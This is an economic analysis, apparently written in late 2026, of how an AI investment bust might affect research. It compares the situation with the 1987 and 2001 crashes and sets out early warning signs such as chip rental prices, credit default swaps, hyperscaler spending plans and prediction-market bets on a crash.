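When Bell Labs shrank, outside researchers also lost a place to work. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes how academics from around the world used to spend summers there on work they could not have done elsewhere. During the slump, American researchers and managers proposed a public replacement that would employ about 1,200 researchers and receive $300 million a year from a tax on the industry, according to Research Money's *Boosting long-term telecom research subject of new debate as industry crisis lingers*. In 2006 the National Research Council was still warning that support for telecoms research had fallen off.

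Computing research outside telecoms did much better. Google's spending on research and development rose from $16.5 million in 2001 to $91 million in 2003, according to the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. The NSF's budget grew by about a quarter between 2001 and 2004. The crash did not start another long decline in attendance at AI conferences. Some work also moved to other institutions. Yann LeCun, who helped build the cheque-reading neural network at Bell Labs, later led a group at New York University, which Communications of the ACM counts among the places where neural networks developed before the current boom.

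This is encouraging for computer science as a whole, but less so for OpenAI. The 2001 bust hurt telecoms laboratories because the boom had been in telecoms. This time the boom is in AI, so AI developers are in Lucent's position. Universities could also have afforded to take over most AI research of the early 2000s, but none could take over a research programme that uses billions of dollars of compute a year.

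### Who would gain from a crash?

Croucher, writing in Newsweek, expects a limited crash to help AI, because investors would put their money into products that earn a return. Croucher also quotes Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners, who thinks slower spending would make the boom last longer. The argument holds only if frightened investors can still tell good projects from bad ones. Croucher accepts that a long crash could deprive promising start-ups of funding along with speculative ones, and that the damage would be much worse if lenders panicked as well as shareholders.

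In *The end of the winters* (2025), the researcher and blogger Carlos Fenollosa is more optimistic about research itself, predicting an "AI autumn" at worst. He argues that earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless programs, whereas today's models would remain valuable even if they never improved. Without easy money, he expects researchers to look for smaller models and more efficient designs. Shortages do encourage that kind of work, but developers also find efficient methods by running many experiments, which by Denain and Wu's figures cost far more than the final training runs. A bust would leave developers less money for those experiments.

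Many frontier developers see capital as their main limit. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg that companies working at the frontier are "just going to need access to capital". She was preparing to sell shares, so she had reason to emphasise the need for money, but Anthropic's spending supports her claim. Buntz's publication, R&D World, puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than that of any of seven large American drug companies and more than the NSF's annual budget for all of science. If investors stopped paying for work on this scale, only the hyperscalers and a few governments could take it over.

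China might be one of those governments. In December 2025, Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* argued that a crash would help Chinese developers because they get more of their money from the state and concentrate on cheap, practical models. It predicted that American companies would raise prices and turn to military contracts, and that developing countries would buy Chinese systems that would later be hard to replace. Part of the argument has held up poorly, because it relied on a claim that language models had reached a plateau, just before a year of rapid progress, and because American developers have since cut their prices.

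Chinese developers are also less sheltered than the argument suggests. MiniMax and Z.ai, which both have small sales, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both stocks fell sharply in July when a Chinese competitor released a better model. The two companies have also been able to spend less on finding out what works by reading published research on American models or training on the models' answers. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving in how the companies divided their compute. MiniMax fits the pattern, since it spent a larger share on final training runs, but Z.ai does not.

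If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up fairly soon. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's tests of hacking skills, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. Moving ahead would be harder, because Chinese companies would then have to pay for experiments that others had been doing for them. They would not lack researchers, since China accounted for 33 of the hundred most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. A crash limited to the United States would probably erase most of the American lead, but Chinese developers would move ahead only if their government or their parent companies spent far more than they do now.

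### Research on second-hand chips

A bust would leave a lot of equipment behind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the total. Training Grok 4 took about 246 million hours of H100 time. One per cent of the world's chips could do that in about seven weeks if they were in the same place or well connected.

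Those chips could become very cheap to rent. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To recover the $38 billion over five years and cover running costs, the builder needs about $8.5 billion a year before interest. A buyer who bought the site out of bankruptcy for a tenth of its original cost would need about $1.7 billion a year, and could charge a fifth as much. At that price, a run that once cost $490 million would cost about $100 million. A national laboratory or a group of universities could occasionally pay for one, though not for the hundreds of experiments that come before it.

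Salaries would limit the savings from cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's breakdown of earlier frontier models, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs and hardware for 47 to 67 per cent. If hardware costs fell to a fifth and pay stayed the same, developing a model would still cost roughly half as much as before. Pay would probably fall too, since many researchers would be looking for work.

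Researchers could also do a lot without training a large model from scratch. They could adapt open-weight models to new subjects, study how the models work internally, and look for ways to run them with less compute. They would have plenty of help from AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models.

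All of this would depend on companies continuing to publish strong models, and those companies need investors too. The cheap chips would also wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

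## Which early signs would show that a downturn has begun?

A fall in demand for AI would probably appear first in customer usage and AI chip rental prices. It would reach research grants last, perhaps a year or more later. The signs were mixed in early December 2026. Lenders wanted far more interest from the weakest borrowers and some chip rental prices had slipped, but customers were still using more AI each month and the biggest chip buyers planned to spend more in 2027. Share prices react sooner than most of these signs but have given several false alarms. Revenue is much more reliable but usually confirms a downturn months after the downturn begins.

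### Use and renewals

The quickest measures of demand are Ramp's monthly figures for American businesses and OpenRouter's counts of the tokens that pass through its service. Renewals are harder to track because companies rarely publish them. They should also fall later than token use, since metered customers can cut back at any time.

Usage didn't fall in the earlier busts, so it gave no warning of them. Symbolics' income from services doubled while its product sales almost halved, and internet traffic kept doubling through the telecoms crash. Falling usage would be strong evidence of a demand collapse, but an investment bust can happen even while usage is growing.

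A single bad month is weak evidence of a downturn. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI dipped in June 2025, just before a year of very rapid growth. December figures are hard to interpret because offices close, but January's will show whether companies have set tighter budgets. A 10 per cent drop in spending over three months would be a reasonable warning sign, and a more serious one if token use also fell.

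### What it costs to rent a chip

Owners of AI chips rent them out by the hour or on contracts of up to five years. Rents should fall quickly when demand drops, because an owner would rather accept a lower rent than earn nothing from an idle chip. Ornn, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis all publish rental indices. On 4 December the price agency Platts began daily estimates for four Nvidia chips, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

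All of these indices cover only part of the market. Most buyers and sellers agree prices in private, and Platts gets its figures from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* says the older indices also have limited coverage, with little data from the hyperscalers. An index can also be slow to register a crash. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* says its index rejects any price that moves implausibly far in one step, which filters out errors but could also exclude prices from the first days of a real collapse.

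Falling chip rents have already misled people at least once. Carmen Li, the head of Silicon Data, says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents for every chip fell in 2025 and that people expected them to keep falling forever. AI developers' revenue rose sharply over the same period. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which relies on Ornn's data, reports that rents for Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 fell to about 23 per cent below their January level in the first quarter of 2026.

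GPU rental prices then rose sharply. The B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, and Tunguz found that its price tended to jump around the release of new AI models. By early December it cost $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months before, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

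High rents can also be a bad sign, though. Matt Phillips of Axios (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that chip rents rose this year while token prices fell, although investors treat both as measures of the same demand. At roughly this summer's prices, a company that rented a chip for $6.38 an hour and sold tokens at $2 per million had to sell 3.2 million tokens an hour to cover the rent. At roughly this autumn's prices, $8.92 an hour and $0.95 per million tokens, it has to sell 9.4 million. Better software lets each chip produce more tokens, but a company that still can't sell enough to cover the rent will lose money and may hand its chips back.

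Contract prices for renting Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 per cent in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. It was the first monthly fall for many of those contracts. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a summary of reporting by The Information, quotes an unnamed executive who saw rents on multi-year contracts fall more steeply, by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, had just signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At an event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

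SpaceX also cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) from $15 to $15.50 an hour down to $10 to $12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at around $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53.

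None of this shows that demand has fallen. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. CafeF adds that new American export rules have left spare chips in parts of Asia, which would lower rental prices even if demand hadn't changed. The H200 lease is also small. At $5 an hour per chip, it would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, while Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach $3.1 billion a month.

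Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and are rising for large, well-connected blocks. Musk has an interest in keeping rents high, but he was also publicly asking other companies to rent chips to him, which would be surprising if there were a glut.

Chip owners rarely disclose how fully they use their chips, so the best evidence is indirect. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had taken on too many servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). World Journal reported that one well-known start-up was already reselling capacity, even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month.

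A fall in chip rents should count as a warning only if it is larger than those of 2026. Rents for the H200 dropped by about 25% that year before recovering, and those for the H100 and B200 fell almost as far in the first quarter. A useful threshold might be a fall of a third that lasts three months, in long contracts for large clusters. The fall should also cover several generations of chips, since a new model can make an old one cheaper without any change in demand.

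### Orders and spending plans

Large suppliers publish their backlog every quarter, but it can stay high well into a slump because it falls only when the supplier delivers or the customer gets out of the contract. Shortages also hide the first cuts in orders. Tom's Guide's *Did the AI bubble just pop?* reports that hyperscalers receive 60 to 70 per cent of the memory chips they ask for. A company that asks for 100 units and gets 65 could reduce its order to 85 and still get 65, so the supplier's sales wouldn't change.

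Cisco's quarterly revenue rose until the quarter ending in January 2001, when it reached about $6.7 billion. It fell by 30 per cent in the next quarter.

Changes to existing contracts are a better early sign of a downturn than the size of the backlog. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump*, published in a personal newsletter, that Nvidia has cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and that these now depend on the neoclouds raising the money to buy the equipment. He also cites a CNBC report that Microsoft chose not to renew a deal with Oracle. But Microsoft was building more of its own capacity, so its total need for capacity may not have fallen. The new limits on data centres could make such changes harder to interpret, since they could give OpenAI and Anthropic a way out of contracts they no longer want, but could also end contracts the companies still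 want.

Oracle's backlog is the most important one to watch because so much of it depends on OpenAI. OpenAI's $300 billion order makes up as much as 45 per cent of the backlog, which implies a total of at least $667 billion. If OpenAI deferred or cut a substantial part of that order, it would be a warning even if Oracle signed many new contracts with other customers.

Hyperscalers update their capital expenditure plans when they report results, next in late January. These plans matter more to chipmakers than any other figure, but they change late. American telecoms carriers' spending peaked in 2000, the same year as their shares, and fell for the next three years. The reason for a cut is as important as its size. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in October came from late deliveries, which are a sign of shortage. If two of the four largest hyperscalers lowered their plans for 2027 because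 customers were buying less, that would suggest that a downturn had begun.

### The price of lending to AI companies

Lenders can lose everything they lend but gain only the interest, so they have reason to worry sooner than shareholders. One measure of their worry is the spread, which is how much more interest a company pays than a safe borrower such as the American government. Another is the price of a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if the company defaults. On 4 December, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt for five years cost a record $3.85 a year, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

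That price implies a probability of default. If lenders would recover 40 per cent of their money, as traders usually assume, a default costs the insurer $60. The insurer then breaks even if the yearly chance of default is p, where:

p = 3.85 / 60 ≈ 6.4 per cent

Over five years that comes to a little more than one in four. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* reports that insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost $13.14 on 25 November, which implies a chance of about two in three. The true probabilities are almost certainly lower, because sellers of insurance charge more than their expected losses to compensate for the risk.

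The price of Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS), which insure against the company defaulting, is an especially noisy measure because many buyers use them to bet against AI in general. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* reports that investors traded about $5 billion of these contracts in seven weeks of autumn 2025, up from little more than $200 million a year earlier. Banks that lend money to build Oracle's data centres also buy them, in case Oracle can't pay the rent. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought the banks' buying might influence the price more than the bets against AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The price can therefore rise because construction is going ahead.

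Insuring Oracle's debt cost $1.25 at the time of that warning, a three-year high. AI revenue multiplied over the following year, so it would have been badly wrong to treat the high price as a sign that demand for AI was about to fall. It was an accurate warning about Oracle's own debts. The price has since tripled and is now almost twice its 2008 record of $1.98.

Credit spreads were also a good early sign of the telecoms crash. Spreads on American junk bonds rose from about 5 to about 9 percentage points during 2000, before Cisco's sales fell or Winstar went bankrupt. The market for credit default swaps was still small and new, so no useful record of them exists from that time.

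So far lenders are mainly worried about a few companies. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026) describes an analysis of 110 bonds in which the typical spread widened over three months by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, 1.78 for Oracle and 1.18 for data-centre projects. It widened by only 0.30 points for chipmakers and 0.18 for the largest cloud companies. If the increase for the cloud companies reached a full point, it would mean lenders had begun to doubt companies that can pay for most of their plans themselves. Oracle's increase is already a warning sign of an investment bust among heavy borrowers.

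Credit and share prices can also move in opposite directions. In the last week of November, American shares had their best week since 2022 after Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, but the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, CoreWeave and even Nvidia rose to record highs.

### Venture funding and hiring

PitchBook and Crunchbase, two companies that track private investment, publish venture funding totals every quarter. After the dot-com boom, venture funding quickly followed share prices down. American venture investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to $40 billion in 2001 and just over $20 billion in 2002.

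A few very large funding rounds can hide a fall in investment in other AI companies, and so can money that AI companies invest in one another. Martin reports in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?* that the Bank for International Settlements found that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. A total that excludes this money would be a better guide to what outside investors think. Worldwide corporate investment in AI fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023 without starting a winter, so the warning level should be a larger fall, such as half within a year. OpenAI's reduced funding round is a bad sign, but Anthropic's record share sale shows that investors have not given up on the industry.

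Venture funding could also fall before demand does, because many of the heaviest buyers of AI depend on investors' money.

Companies hire less once they know their orders are weak, which took Symbolics only a few months. Today the job site Indeed tracks advertisements that mention AI, and many American employers have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, which state governments publish. The advertisements are an ambiguous measure because they include those from, say, a bank that wants accountants who can use a chatbot. Developers might also recruit fewer programmers because AI now does more of the programming. A hiring freeze for researchers at two or more of the profitable companies would be stronger evidence of a downturn.

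### Grants and conferences

The NSF publishes its budget and grants, but these would show few signs of a commercial downturn until long after it started. DARPA began cutting its AI funding more than a year after orders for Lisp machines weakened. Grants can also shrink for political reasons, so American cuts would be better evidence of a winter if Europe and Asia made similar cuts.

Conference attendance peaked in 1986, the same year that orders for Lisp machines began to fall, rather than later as might be expected. This was probably because so many attendees were there to sell something. Today's large AI conferences attract many recruiters and corporate sponsors, who might also stop coming early in a downturn. Paper submissions measure research more directly, although AI has made papers much easier to write. Two consecutive years of decline in both grants and attendance would be a serious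 warning.

The warning levels in the table are rough judgements, set high enough to exclude the false alarms of the past two years.

| Sign | Latest value | Around 1987 or 2001 | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on AI (Ramp) | Up 1.65% in October, with token use up nearly 30% | Use kept growing in both busts | Spending down 10% over three months |
| Chip rents | B200 at $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 in three months; B300 contracts down 10% in November | No comparable record | Large, long contracts down by a third for three months |
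| Backlog | Oracle's at least $667bn | Shortages hid the slump until early 2001 | OpenAI defers or cuts a large part of its order |
| Capital expenditure plans | About $1tn expected from four hyperscalers in 2027 | Peaked in 2000, then fell for three years | Two of the four cut plans because of weak demand |
| Credit | Oracle's CDS at $3.85 per $100; largest cloud companies' spreads up 0.18 points | Junk-bond spreads nearly doubled during 2000 | Largest cloud companies' spreads up a full point |
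| Venture funding | OpenAI's round cut from $30bn to $20bn | Down about 60% in 2001 | Outside money down by half in a year |
| Hiring | – | Symbolics' layoffs came within months of weaker orders | Research hiring freezes at profitable companies |
| Research grants | NSF budget of $8.75bn for all subjects in 2026 | DARPA's cuts began over a year after orders fell | Two years of cuts in several countries |
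| Conference attendance | About 101,000 in 2025 | Peaked in 1986, as orders turned down | Two years of decline |

### Early share prices and late revenue

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so they can fall as soon as investors change their minds. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, ten months before Cisco's revenue did. A chipmaker's revenue falls later because it records deliveries that customers ordered months earlier. Reporting adds a further delay. Nvidia's record quarter ended on 25 October, and the public learned about it more than three weeks later.

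However, investors often change their minds. In January 2025, some sold Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek's cheap model, reasonably arguing that companies would buy fewer chips if AI needed less compute. Within two weeks, Alphabet had announced capital expenditure of $75 billion for the year and Amazon about $100 billion, both large increases. Nvidia's shares were back at a record by late June.

The correction of early 2026 was a more convincing sign of a downturn because the price of renting chips was falling along with share prices. But no downturn had begun, as Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, rental prices recovered in the spring, and Nvidia's shares set another record in October. Two signs that point the same way are therefore not enough to show that a downturn has begun, particularly when neither measures what customers are doing.

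Financial journalists have a similar record. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) describes a study by academics at Cambridge and London Business School, who used language models to read almost 800,000 articles from 170 years of The Economist. On average, the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a major market collapse within six months, but collapses followed about 5.7 per cent of the time. Unusually intense warnings did tend to come before poor returns, especially for technology shares. The researchers' index was higher in September 2026 than at the peak of the dot-com bubble.

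The present fall is much deeper than those false alarms. By 1 December an index of semiconductor shares was 45 per cent below its peak, and Oracle's shares were down 70 per cent. A fall that size can do damage even if investors are wrong about demand, because it makes raising money more expensive for every company.

### Telling a bust from a collapse

Four of the signs, read together, can distinguish an investment bust from a demand collapse. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause.

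| Cause | Token use | Spending on AI | Chip rents | Chip orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders refuse money to sound projects | Up | Up | Up | Down | Investment bust |
| Companies have built too much | Up | Up | Down | Down | Investment bust |
| Prices fall faster than use grows | Up | Down | Depends on efficiency | Depends on efficiency | Demand collapse |
| Customers give up on AI | Down | Down | Down | Down | Demand collapse, then investment bust |

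Rents are the most useful of the four signs for explaining a fall in chip orders. If orders drop while rents rise, customers still want compute but financing has fallen short. If orders and rents both drop while token use keeps growing, there are too many chips. The weak rents for small clusters in November look a little like overbuilding, but chip orders were still growing in the latest figures, and large clusters may still be scarce.

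When spending falls but token use rises, spending is falling because AI is getting cheaper, not because customers are losing interest. Research is then more likely to continue, because people will usually work to improve a cheap and popular product but may not improve one that customers have abandoned.

None of these four signs is enough to identify a winter, because in a winter research and interest also shrink for years. Evidence of a winter would be a demand collapse or investment bust followed by at least two years of fewer research jobs, smaller grants and lower conference attendance. The evidence would be stronger if universities and companies without large debts were also cutting back. Looking only at Bell Labs after 2001, for example, would have wrongly suggested a winter in computer science as a whole.

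### Bets on a crash

Some people have put money on these questions. The prediction market Polymarket runs one on whether the AI bubble will burst. According to the rules in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the answer is yes if at least three events on a list happen within 90 days of the period in question. The list includes:

- Nvidia's shares close 50 per cent below their all-time high.
- A fund that tracks semiconductor shares closes 40 per cent below its high.
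- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rent for an H100 stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.

On 10 October traders put the chance of this happening by the end of 2026 at 6 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Most of the fall in shares came after that. Semiconductor shares have since fallen far enough to meet their condition, and Nvidia came within three percentage points of meeting its own. The H100 is far from $1, having cost $2.35 in the spring according to the markets site Parameter. None of the five conditions measures what customers spend, so if Nvidia fell a little further and Microsoft bought OpenAI, the bubble would count as having burst even if demand were booming.

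In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus chose conditions tied more directly to demand. They define a crash as at least two of three events: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter is below $8.5 billion. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is, which implies a crash probability of about 17 per cent.

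The industry has grown so much that these conditions are now almost impossible to meet. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have to fall by 92 per cent from its latest level, whereas Lucent's sales fell by 59 per cent in the worst of the telecoms crash. Remmelt will almost certainly lose the bet, but that is little evidence about the chance of a crash from here. A new bet would need conditions defined as percentage falls from a recent peak.

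Traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, put the chance of the S&P 500 passing 8,000 points during 2026 at 72 per cent on 13 October and 6 per cent on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). The index covers large American companies in general, so this bet is only loosely about AI. But traders on both markets were least worried within a week of Nvidia's peak, which is a reason not to expect much advance warning from them.
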